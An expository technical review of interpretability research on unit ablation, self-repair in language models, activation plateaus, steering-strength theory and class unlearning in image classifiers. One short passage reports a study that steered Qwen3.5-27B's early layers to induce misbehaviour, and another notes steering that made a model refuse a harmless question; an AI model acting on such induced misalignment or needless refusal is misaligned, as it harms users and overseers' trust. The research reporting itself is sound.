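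Randomly removing units from real networks does leave accuracy nearly level at first. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) randomly removed between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer of three small image classifiers. Removing the smaller fractions barely changed accuracy. At 50%, the effect varied widely between classes. In one network, removing half of the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points for one class and by only 0.4 for another. Meyes and colleagues suggest that some classes may be represented more redundantly than others.

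Greedy removal can miss pairs of units that back each other up. Removing either unit alone has no effect, so the procedure chooses neither until no remaining unit has an effect on its own. A greedy curve can therefore make a class look harder to remove than it is, because a better choice of units might remove it sooner. Ranking units by their individual effects, as Bau and colleagues did, misses such pairs for the same reason. Testing every pair in a layer of 512 units would take 130,816 ablations for each class.

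### When later layers compensate

Removing a unit can also change what later layers compute, because it changes their inputs. If those layers partly compensate for the loss, accuracy on the class falls more slowly as units are removed than each unit's own contribution would suggest. This compensation happens without retraining, so the weights stay the same.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For each layer, they compared two effects on the logit of the model's top token:

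- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit.
- The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation could also disrupt later computations. When they removed one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, a later attention layer often contributed more to the same token. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

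Late MLP layers, which process each token separately, also contributed to the recovery. They normally lower the top token's logit, but they lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, was one suspected cause of compensation because it encourages a network to spread information across units. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout spread class information in AlexNet, which made the loss of any single unit much less damaging. But dropout is not required for compensation, since the model in the Hydra study compensated without being trained with it.

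Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that later components compensate when a single attention head (one component of an attention layer) is removed. They found this in several model families and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the removal.

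Part of this repair comes from the normalisation step before the logits. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, and rescaling them to the standard size amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

This rescaling cannot restore a correct prediction because, apart from any constant terms, it multiplies every logit by the same factor. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and its closest rival 14.8, and a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token alone. Removing the head leaves logits of 14.5 and 14.8. If normalisation then amplifies both by 2%, they become 14.79 and 15.10. The correct token's logit is now only 0.21 below its original value, rather than 0.5, but the rival's is still higher. Some of the measured self-repair therefore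 affects confidence without affecting accuracy.

Compensation that protects the margin can stretch a suppression curve or change its shape. If later layers restored 70% of the lost margin at every strength, each flip point would move to about 3.3 times its original strength. This would stretch the curve without changing the ratio between the strengths at 90% and 10% accuracy. If compensation worked up to a limit and then failed, accuracy could plateau and then fall steeply. Variation between inputs would spread out the flip points and make the fall more gradual.

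These studies do not show which of these happens, because they removed one layer or head at a time and recorded the logit of one token. A direct test would gradually weaken a component, record the margin and then repeat the sweep with the compensating component removed too.

Some compensation may also be a side effect of how language models normally work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added, even in intact models. The reversal grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. If a layer adds 1 to a logit and the next layer subtracts 0.3 in response, removing the first layer lowers the logit by only 0.7, even though no backup unit has become active. Such proportional correction would stretch a response curve without giving it a plateau.

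Image classifiers may behave differently. Patrawala and colleagues cite work on vision transformers in which layers tend to reinforce one another.

### Removing autoencoder features

Sharma removed eight aircraft features, and no labels changed. This experiment provides the margins that the early studies lack. Sharma also recorded the target logit and the probability, and compared each run with one that used rebuilt activations but had no feature removed, so that the measured changes would exclude the error from rebuilding the activations.

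| Feature removed throughout the image | Loss of target logit | Loss of margin | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Wing and engine area of the Boeing 747 | 0.237 | 0.352 | 0% |
| Rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 | 0.073 | 0.114 | 0% |
| Windows of airliners | 0.074 | 0.016 | 0% |

The average probability of the correct class fell by less than 0.001, but the margins show that most of the features contribute a little. Removing a random feature instead changed the margin by only about 0.001 on average.

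Removing a feature can also affect the logit and the margin differently. Removing the landing gear or the window features lowered the target logit by about the same amount, but removing the windows reduced the margin only a seventh as much as removing the landing gear did. This is probably because the rival classes include other airliners, which have similar windows, so their logits fall too.

Surplus evidence probably explains why the labels survive better than compensation by later layers does. Sharma removed the features just before the final averaging step and the classifier, which leaves little room for later layers to compensate. Blurring a feature's patch and its neighbours reduced the margin about 43 times as much as removing the feature, so if the losses added up, it would take about 43 average features to match the blur.

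Flovik, by contrast, could suppress a whole class through one feature. The interventions differ, so this does not prove that aircraft classes are more redundant. Setting a feature to zero removes only that feature's contribution, while Flovik's weight scaling keeps shrinking every activation in the feature's decoder column and can remove much more. Sharma's autoencoder also has 8,192 features for 70 classes, so the evidence for one aircraft may be spread across many features. Removing features in groups, as Sharma proposes for future work, would show how many a class can lose.

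### Can single neurons be readable and still redundant?

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this problem had been overstated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary checks. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

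A neuron can have a clear function and still be dispensable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested language models by switching neurons off. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Yet they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so the evidence was spread across many neurons but still interpretable.

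The order of removal matters here too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that, in the companion study, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Removing the weakest activations is the reverse of greedy removal, so a long plateau is expected. An average over many tokens can also hide severe damage to a rare one, just as overall accuracy hid the loss of waterfalls in AlexNet.

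Greedy removal can miss backup neurons, because removing one of them alone has no effect. If neurons have readable descriptions, a researcher could use these to find all the neurons related to a class, including backups, and remove them together. Removing the same neurons one by one and recording the margin after each removal would then show whether the classifier kept recognizing the class because of surplus evidence or because of backups.

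## Steering language models: flat regions, S-shaped curves and saturation

Suppressing a token or a group of tokens in a language model is class suppression with tens or hundreds of thousands of classes. Researchers usually steer these models many layers before the logits, so the straight-line formulas for the last layer no longer hold. As the strength rises, a model can keep choosing the same token for two different reasons:

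- In a label plateau, the logits move from the start, but the top token stays the same until a rival overtakes it.
- In an output plateau, later layers absorb the push, so the logits and probabilities barely move either.

Accuracy stays flat during both label plateaus and output plateaus, but the margin shrinks during a label plateau and holds steady during an output plateau. Flovik's curves for image classifiers come from steering at the last layer, which can produce only label plateaus, so they are not evidence about output plateaus.

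### Flat regions inside the network

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for output plateaus between two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". After the first layer, they replaced the last token's activations with a mixture of the two prompts' activations, shifting the mixture from one prompt to the other in 50 steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activations had moved.

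The final activations barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The logit difference between the two prompts' top tokens followed the same pattern, so the model's output plateaued too. When the prompts meant nearly the same thing ("a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust"), the change was close to linear. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions, where the output hardly depends on the exact activations, and that prompts with different meanings usually lie in different regions.

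They then repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training, while untrained networks gave nearly straight lines. The effect was weaker but still clear when they blended the activations after the seventh layer.

These jumps are the sudden changes in margin that would justify comparing a suppression curve to a phase transition, at least for a single input. They do not show that all inputs in a class would flip at the same strength. Blending moves from one prompt to another, so if the two lie in different regions, it must cross a boundary somewhere between 0 and 1. Steering has no such endpoint, and one input may lie near a boundary in the steering direction while another lies far from it, so inputs could flip at different strengths even if each jump were abrupt.

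Output plateaus seem to come from training on real text. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) pushed activations of the small language model GPT-2 in random directions. The plateaus were flatter around activations the model had produced itself than around artificial ones, even when the researchers built the artificial ones from realistic combinations of autoencoder features.

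Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, tested which parts of a larger GPT-2 produce the plateaus. Each additional layer between the edit and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. Freezing the outputs of the MLP layers removed the plateaus, whereas freezing the attention layers made little difference. A version of the model without normalisation had almost the same plateaus.

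An output plateau requires layers that remove a larger share of a small push than of a large one, which the nonlinear MLP layers can do. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that a vector added to the residual stream shrinks exponentially over the following layers. If the layers remove the same share of every push, this shrinkage only stretches the curve, like the proportional correction that Patrawala and colleagues found.

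### Newer tests of the plateaus

One proposed explanation is error correction. Language models probably represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and each active feature adds a little noise to others. A network that filters out this noise should react sooner to a push along one feature's direction than to an equal push spread over several.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models. They rotated an activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, such as one for wealth or gender, and recorded the angle at which the effect near the output crossed a threshold. Then they repeated the test with mixtures of two directions. They assume that the effect depends on a weighted sum of the push's components along the feature directions, each raised to the power $p$.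 If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture must then go further than a pure direction by a factor of

$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

At $p = 2$ the factor is 1, so mixtures and pure directions work equally well. The average $p$ was 2.42 for directions built from contrasting prompts and 2.03 for random ones. An exponent of 2.42 means a mixture needs a push about 6% larger than a pure direction. The effect of using feature directions is therefore consistent but small, although imperfect estimates of the directions may have weakened it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the plateaus could also reflect a general robustness unrelated to error correction. One of their models was Gemma-2-9B, while Janiak and colleagues had found that Gemma did not fit the pattern.

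In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) describe the flat regions as basins. They moved activations along circles and measured how strongly the next few layers stretched or compressed each part of the path. Natural activations lay in compressed parts, separated by parts that the layers stretched. Artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one basin.

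On this view, steering works when it moves an activation from one basin into another, and fails when it stops short or overshoots. Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, which amounts to suppressing tokens in every other script. For each token, their method found the neighbouring basin along the steering direction and set the strength so that the activation landed at that basin's most compressed point. The table gives the share of top predictions in each script. The rest were tokens such as punctuation, which belong to no particular script.

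| How the strength was chosen | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| For each token, from the basins | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| For each token, best possible | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

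Choosing the strength from the basins helped only slightly on Wikipedia, but on other web text it removed a fifth of the remaining non-Chinese predictions. The method doesn't use the predicted token to set the strength, so the basins must carry some information about how much steering each input needs. The bottom row shows how much worse a fixed strength does because inputs need different amounts of steering. It also shows that steering has a limit, since no strength could turn some tokens, mostly the second halves of English words, into anything but English.

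### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave out the intermediate layers to study the effect of the softmax alone. They divide the vocabulary into separate groups of tokens called concepts, which in their example are lower-case letters, upper-case letters and Greek letters. Each context contains letters from only one concept, and each letter is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of another. The simplified model gives each context an unconstrained list of activations, computes the logits with one linear layer, and has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.

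The steering vector is the average activation over contexts of the target concept minus the average over a set of contrasting contexts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add this vector, so suppression corresponds to a negative strength. If $\beta$ again stands for the amount subtracted, the probability of token $z$ becomes

$$p_\beta(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{-\beta M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{-\beta M(z')}}$$

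The response $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in the target contexts minus its average log-probability in the contrasting ones. It is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Like all last-layer steering, this method reweights the output with a separate factor for each token.

In an invented example, the alphabet has two letters per concept. The context is lower-case and the contrasting contexts are upper-case. The responses are 3 for "a", 1 for "b", −2.8 for each upper-case letter and 0 for each Greek letter.

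| Amount subtracted, $\beta$ | "a" | "b" | Lower-case total | Upper-case total | Greek total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 35% | 77% | 15% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 32% | 56% | 36% | 9% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% | 14% | 81% | 5% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99% | 0.4% |

The Greek letters' probability rises to a single peak and then falls, as it does for most tokens under linear steering. It rises at first because the lower-case letters become less likely, then falls as the upper-case letters take over more of the probability.

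The probability of the letter "b" also rises at first, although "b" belongs to the concept being suppressed. At $\beta = 0.5$ it has replaced "a" as the most likely token, so the label has changed but the answer is still a lower-case letter. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, for one family of datasets, target tokens peak only at positive strengths, which would rule out such a rise under suppression, but their proof covers only contexts from outside the target concept. Suppression matters most in contexts where the target concept is likely, and there the concept's less likely tokens can gain probability before losing it.

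### The S-shaped curve

The probability of the whole target concept behaves more simply than the probabilities of its tokens. It falls throughout, according to

$$P(\beta) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{r - \nu(\beta)}{2}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the logarithm of the concept's odds before steering, and $\tanh$ is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The function $\nu$ starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the average response inside the concept minus the average outside it. If this difference were constant, $P$ would follow the standard logistic curve, but the averages shift as probability moves between tokens, which stretches some parts of the S and compresses others.

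This curve starts flat because the softmax responds weakly when one side's logit is much higher, not because of an output plateau. The slope is proportional to $P(1-P)$, so suppressing a concept with a high initial probability will seem to have little effect at first, although the concept's log-odds fall from the start.

An S-shaped probability curve fits both explanations, but a plot of the log-odds against steering strength would distinguish them. Under the theory, the log-odds decline immediately, and there is a limit to how fast they decline. If later layers absorb small pushes, the log-odds should stay level at first and then decline.

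As the target is suppressed, other concepts can gain or lose probability. A concept gains throughout if its tokens all respond less than every other token, and the upper-case letters in the example gain for this reason. A concept that contains neither the token with the highest response nor the one with the lowest ends with no probability under strong steering in either direction, even if it gained at moderate strengths.

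### The cost in prediction error

Cross-entropy measures how badly a language model predicts text. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. For small strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering raises it by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta^2\,V$$

$V$ is the variance of the responses $M(z)$ under the model's own predictions, averaged over contexts. Because the strength is squared, doubling a small strength quadruples the damage, and subtracting a little of the vector does as much damage as adding the same amount. A vector that shifted every plausible token equally would do no damage because it would not change any prediction.

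The quadratic rule assumes that the model is perfectly trained. Such a model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training data, so every small change makes the model worse. A real model may not be at a minimum on new text, so a small push in one direction might slightly improve its predictions.

### Saturation at large strengths

Strong suppression without normalisation drives the target concept's probability to zero and shifts all the probability to the tokens with the lowest response. With normalisation, the logits instead approach fixed values that do not depend on the prompt. The steering direction, with its sign reversed for suppression, determines these values.

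Because these values are finite, the suppressed tokens keep some probability at every strength. That probability will be negligible if most of these tokens have low logits along the reversed direction, but the curve can level off well above zero if the direction fits the concept poorly. Unless the normalisation step adds constants, the limiting logits for strong suppression are the negatives of those for strong amplification, so the token that amplification would favour most becomes the least likely.

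In the limit of very large steering strength, the model gives the same top token for every prompt, so accuracy is 100% on that token and zero on all others. The same happens in an image classifier when extreme weight scaling leaves only the biases. A fall in accuracy on the target class at very large strengths is therefore not evidence that the steering vector is related to the class.

### How well eleven models fit

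Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards and away from 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They built each vector from 500 generated texts that showed the concept and 500 that did not.

The single-token predictions matched the results well. At middle and late layers, the probabilities of most tracked tokens rose to a peak and then fell, while a few kept rising. Negative strengths produced the same pattern, and none of the tokens that came to dominate were related to the suppressed concept.

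Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength in every model and levelled off at large strengths in both directions. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell as the strength increased.

The S shape of the concept curve was less reliable. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts, and another language model judged whether the concept was present. Most curves were roughly S-shaped, but there were several kinds of exception:

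- Steering early layers gave erratic curves.
- Llama 2 fitted less consistently than the other models, and lying gave messier curves than joy.
- In some ranges of strength, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated.
- When the researchers steered the smallest Gemma 3 model towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again.

They traced the dip to the judge, which counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt removed much of the early rise. With the original prompt, the judge accepted any word related to the concept, even in nonsensical text, so an S-shaped curve does not show that the model was still writing usable text.

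Sampling also hides small absolute changes in probability. A token's probability can rise a hundredfold and still be too low for the token to appear in a few hundred samples. For the same reason, the sampled curves are a weak test of suppression. If a concept rarely appears without steering, as one would expect of evil in answers to ordinary prompts, its curve is already near its minimum at strength zero and has little room to fall. A better test would subtract the vector on prompts that reliably bring out the concept.

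### When nothing happens

Some steering experiments produce no curve. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. They asked 500 trivia questions of seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to predict which answers would be wrong. The classifiers did better than chance, especially in the larger models.

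The researchers then computed the direction that separated wrong answers from right ones. They added it at a single layer, just before the model produced its answer, at strengths of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations of that layer's activations. In all 42 combinations of model and strength, 0% of wrong answers became right.

Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without helping to cause it, or that steering one layer at one position may be too narrow an intervention. The second explanation does not hold for all steering, because Finlayson and colleagues steered only the first token of an answer, at a fairly high strength, and Llama 3 8B Instruct refused to explain why the sky is blue. A third possibility is that the output was on a plateau and three standard deviations were not enough to leave it.

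Correcting an answer is also harder than suppressing one, because a correction requires one particular answer to become the model's top choice, while any other answer can displace a suppressed one. A vector that weakens wrong answers in general contains no information about the capital of a given country, and if the model never learned the fact, no steering strength can supply it. The 0% could therefore mean that steering changed no answers or that it replaced many wrong answers with other wrong ones. Counting the changed answers would distinguish these cases.

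Averages can also make a response look flatter than it is. If half the inputs move up and half move down, the average stays level. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours of a Llama 2 chat model. The study built on earlier findings that the same vector can help on some inputs, do nothing on others and have the opposite effect on the rest. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples used to build the vector differed in similar directions. When those directions vary widely, a single direction probably describes the behaviour poorly, and increasing the strength will not fix that.

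### The usable range

Steering is usable between the lowest strength that has the intended effect and the highest at which the model still writes coherently. The width of this range is best expressed as the ratio of these two strengths, just as a ratio best expresses how abruptly accuracy falls.

In some cases the range may be empty. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3.5-27B misbehave by steering its first 16 layers. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one showed the intended misbehaviour. Only 20% of answers were coherent at strength 3, and 1% at strength 5. The researchers do not claim a phase transition, and they tested too few strengths to show one. A finer sweep between 1 and 3 might find a usable setting.

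*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) scored a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on how well it expressed a concept, followed instructions and wrote fluently. Raising the strength generally improved concept expression but eventually lowered the other two scores, so the combined score peaked at moderate strengths. This pattern was clearest for broad targets and less consistent for detailed ones. Even at a compromise strength, coherence can be much lower than with prompting. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), it averaged 49 under steering, against about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt.

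To find the range, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first raising the strength until the output clearly degenerates, for example because a few tokens get nearly all the probability, and ruling out everything above that point. From the remaining strengths, the engineer then picks the one that affects the concept most while keeping the increase in cross-entropy acceptable. For suppression, it would make sense to stop at the lowest strength that removes the concept, because a higher strength would only add damage.

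A small experiment suggests that the usable range of steering strengths may narrow as models grow. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports steering Gemma 3 models of several sizes towards "owl" as they answered the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (the correct answer is a falcon). The author recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple programming tasks the models failed at the same strength. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still program, but the larger ones became incoherent first, so they had no usable range. Two further questions, tested on the three smallest models, showed the same trend.

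The test is too small to establish a rule, because it used only one simple vector per question and five programming tasks. The author regards the result as a warning that should be followed up with better experiments. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, which would make a false answer especially hard to induce. Other behaviours might not show the trend. One commenter tried a different steering method on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear decline with size.

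Evidence about the upper end of the range points the other way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the highest strength at which models stayed coherent tended to be lower in smaller models. In one comparison, however, the small models and the large one had also received different kinds of extra training, so size may not be the cause. Both findings can be true if larger models tolerate more steering but need a still larger push before their answers change. Janiak and colleagues saw sharper boundaries in larger models, which makes this plausible, but testing it would require measuring both ends of the range on the same models with the same vectors.

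## Where the lost predictions go

A classifier gives every input a label, and its probabilities add up to one, so any labels or probability the target class loses under suppression must go to other classes. Researchers can measure this shift in two ways. Redistribution of labels is the share of target-class images that end up with each of the other labels. Redistribution of probability is the average probability that each of the other classes gains on those images.

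Counting labels and averaging probabilities can give different answers about which class gains most, because a label records only the most probable class and not how close the others were. Suppose an edit removes "automobile" from a network. Of 100 automobile images, 60 now get probabilities of 0.5 for truck, 0.4 for ship and 0.1 for frog, and the other 40 get 0.1 for truck, 0.8 for ship and 0.1 for frog. Truck gains the most labels, with 60% to ship's 40%, but ship gains the most probability, with 56% to truck's 34%.

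Probabilities start to change as soon as suppression begins, but the counts change only when an image reaches its flip point and its label changes.

Flovik's redistribution plot for church images could show either predicted labels or probabilities. Flovik calls it the distribution of predictions in the caption, but describes confidence moving to other classes in the text. If the plot shows labels, its church line must coincide with the accuracy curve, because per-class accuracy is the share of church images labelled "church". If it shows probability, the church line should usually start to fall earlier than the accuracy curve.

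On either reading, the other classes gain the lost predictions as church accuracy collapses. Flovik found this in both ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, and repeated the ResNet-18 plot with all ten autoencoders. Flovik does not name the classes that gain or give their shares in the text, so church images could go mainly to one similar class or spread over several. The photograph that changed from "church" to "golf ball" is a special case because it contained a golf ball. Most church images have no second object for the network to label instead, so their new label depends on which other classes the network represents as similar to churches.

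### One automobile, two interventions

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a car these probabilities: automobile 0.90, truck 0.07, ship 0.02 and frog 0.01. Output reweighting multiplies the automobile probability by a factor $\lambda$ and rescales, which keeps the ratios among the other three. The label changes to truck when $\lambda$ falls to 0.07/0.90, or about 0.078. At $\lambda = 0$, the probabilities are 0.70 for truck, 0.20 for ship and 0.10 for frog.

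Steering at the last layer can send the lost predictions to different classes because it usually changes the other logits too. Suppose each unit of steering lowers the automobile logit by 1, the truck logit by 0.5 and the ship logit by 0.1, and leaves the frog logit unchanged. The truck logit falls more than the ship and frog logits because truck shares many features with automobile.

| Intervention | Automobile | Truck | Ship | Frog | Label |
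|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 7% | 2% | 1% | Automobile |
| Reweighting, $\lambda = 0.078$ | 41% | 41% | 12% | 6% | Tie with truck |
| Reweighting, $\lambda = 0$ | 0% | 70% | 20% | 10% | Truck |
| Steering, $\beta = 2$ | 70% | 15% | 9% | 6% | Automobile |
| Steering, $\beta = 4.23$ | 29% | 19% | 29% | 22% | Tie with ship |
| Steering, $\beta = 10$ | 0.2% | 3% | 41% | 56% | Frog |

Truck starts well ahead of ship, but ship passes it at a suppression strength of 3.1, while both are still behind automobile. The predicted label then changes to ship at about 4.2 and to frog at 6.9. Truck is never the predicted label, although it started as the runner-up and is the class most similar to automobile. These figures are derived from the softmax formula using invented weights, not measured.

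Real networks share features between similar classes. On CIFAR-100, Flovik found an autoencoder feature that was strongly active for babies, boys and girls. Steering against that feature to suppress "baby" could also lower "boy" and "girl", the labels a person would probably choose next. Whether it does depends on how the final layer weights the feature's direction for each class.

### A model that never saw an automobile

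The usual standard for judging either outcome is a model retrained without the suppressed class, since neither is correct in itself. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) trained ResNet-18 without the automobiles in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they showed it automobiles, it labelled most of them as trucks. They repeated this for each of the ten classes, and the model again assigned most images of the missing class to a few similar classes.

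They also took the original network's output for automobile images, removed the automobile probability and rescaled the rest, as in the 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 split above. The retrained network gave truck a much higher probability than this rescaling did. For frogs, too, it concentrated its probability on a few classes more than proportional rescaling would.

A likely reason is that the original network was trained to tell automobiles from trucks. For each automobile in the training set, the standard loss pushes down every wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's current probability, so it pushes down truck, the most probable wrong class, the most. The 7% left for truck at the end of training therefore understates how much the car resembles a truck. A network that never trained on automobiles has not had its truck logit pushed down in this way.

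### Tilting the split towards similar classes

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues correct for this with a method called TREW, short for tilted reweighting. It starts from the rescaled probabilities $\tilde p_i = p_i/(1-p_t)$, where $t$ is the target class, and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the class's similarity $s_i$ to the target:

$$q_i = \frac{\tilde p_i\, e^{\kappa s_i}}{\sum_{k \neq t} \tilde p_k\, e^{\kappa s_k}}, \qquad q_t = 0$$

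$\kappa$ sets the strength of the tilt. It is $\beta$ in the paper, but $\beta$ already stands for steering strength here. At $\kappa = 0$ the split is proportional. If the similarities to automobile were 0.3 for truck, 0.1 for ship and 0 for frog, truck's share in the example would rise from 70% to 88% at $\kappa = 5$ and to 96% at $\kappa = 10$.

The exponential form follows from two requirements. The new probabilities should have a given average similarity to the target class, $\sum_i q_i s_i = c$, and should otherwise stay as close as possible to the original ones. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i q_i \ln(q_i/p_i)$, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The derivation has three steps:

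1. Because $q_t = 0$, replacing $p_i$ by $\tilde p_i$ changes the divergence only by a constant. The distribution closest to the original probabilities is therefore also the one closest to the rescaled ones.
2. Minimizing the divergence under the two constraints (the average similarity, and a total of one) gives $\ln(q_i/\tilde p_i) = \kappa s_i + \text{constant}$, which is the tilted formula.
3. As $\kappa$ grows, the average similarity rises at a rate equal to the variance of the similarities under $q$. This is positive unless all the classes are equally similar, so each achievable $c$ belongs to exactly one $\kappa$.

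Finding the right $c$ requires retraining, which the method is meant to avoid. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues do prove, however, that if the retrained model favours similar classes more than the proportional split does, then every positive tilt up to the ideal one, and some way beyond it, comes closer to the retrained model than no tilt. This guarantee covers the probabilities in the formula, not the network trained towards them.

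To measure similarity, they compare each class's final-layer weights with the target's. They reduce the weight rows to their main directions of variation, take the cosine of the angle between each pair, and pass the results through a softmax. At their standard setting, $\kappa = 10$, truck's factor for automobiles is only about 1.4 times the average for the other eight classes, which would raise truck's share in the example from 70% to 77%.

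The formula also shows how steering can move predictions away from the classes that should receive them. Suppose the steering direction is the target's own row of final-layer weights, $w_t$. Steering then multiplies the odds of class $i$ by $e^{-\beta (w_i \cdot w_t)}$. If the rows have similar lengths, $w_i \cdot w_t$ is largest for the classes most similar to the target, so steering penalizes the classes that TREW favours. Flovik's steering used a decoder column instead of a weight row, so the size of this effect there is unknown.

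Finally, TREW trains the network for ten passes to produce the tilted probabilities. Examples of the remaining classes keep their usual labels, and automobile images have $q$ as the desired output. A variant that needs less compute updates only two randomly chosen layers. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation, contains the same method and its test under earlier names.

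### The nearest-class test

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compare a suppressed network with a retrained one by testing how often automobile images pass for trucks. They train a small classifier to separate trucks from the other remaining classes using only the network's truck logit. Then they give it the truck logits of automobile images and record how many it accepts as trucks. They chose truck because it had the highest acceptance rate of all the remaining classes in retrained models.

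In the retrained models, 90.1% of automobiles had a truck logit resembling a real truck's. This share can differ from the share labelled "truck". The table gives results for three pairs of a removed class and its nearest class. SalUn is an earlier method that changes only the weights most important to the target class. Random relabelling trains the network on target images with random labels. *Deep Unlearning* is the projection method that removes many directions at once.

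| Method | Digit 8, nearest 3 | Automobile, nearest truck | Beaver, nearest shrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 74.6% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| TREW | 71.3% | 83.6% | 71.4% |
| More training on the other classes only | 58.7% | 76.7% | 56.8% |
| *Deep Unlearning* | 49.6% | 52.2% | 39.2% |
| Random relabelling | 46.1% | 35.2% | 11.1% |
| SalUn | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

In the study's single-class experiments, every method in the table reduced average accuracy on the target class to zero, but on another measure their scores for automobiles ranged from 6.5% to 83.6%. After SalUn, the truck logit can still be used to distinguish automobiles from trucks, which reveals that the network was once trained on automobiles. In two-dimensional maps of the networks' activations, automobiles still formed a separate cluster after SalUn but merged with trucks after retraining or TREW.

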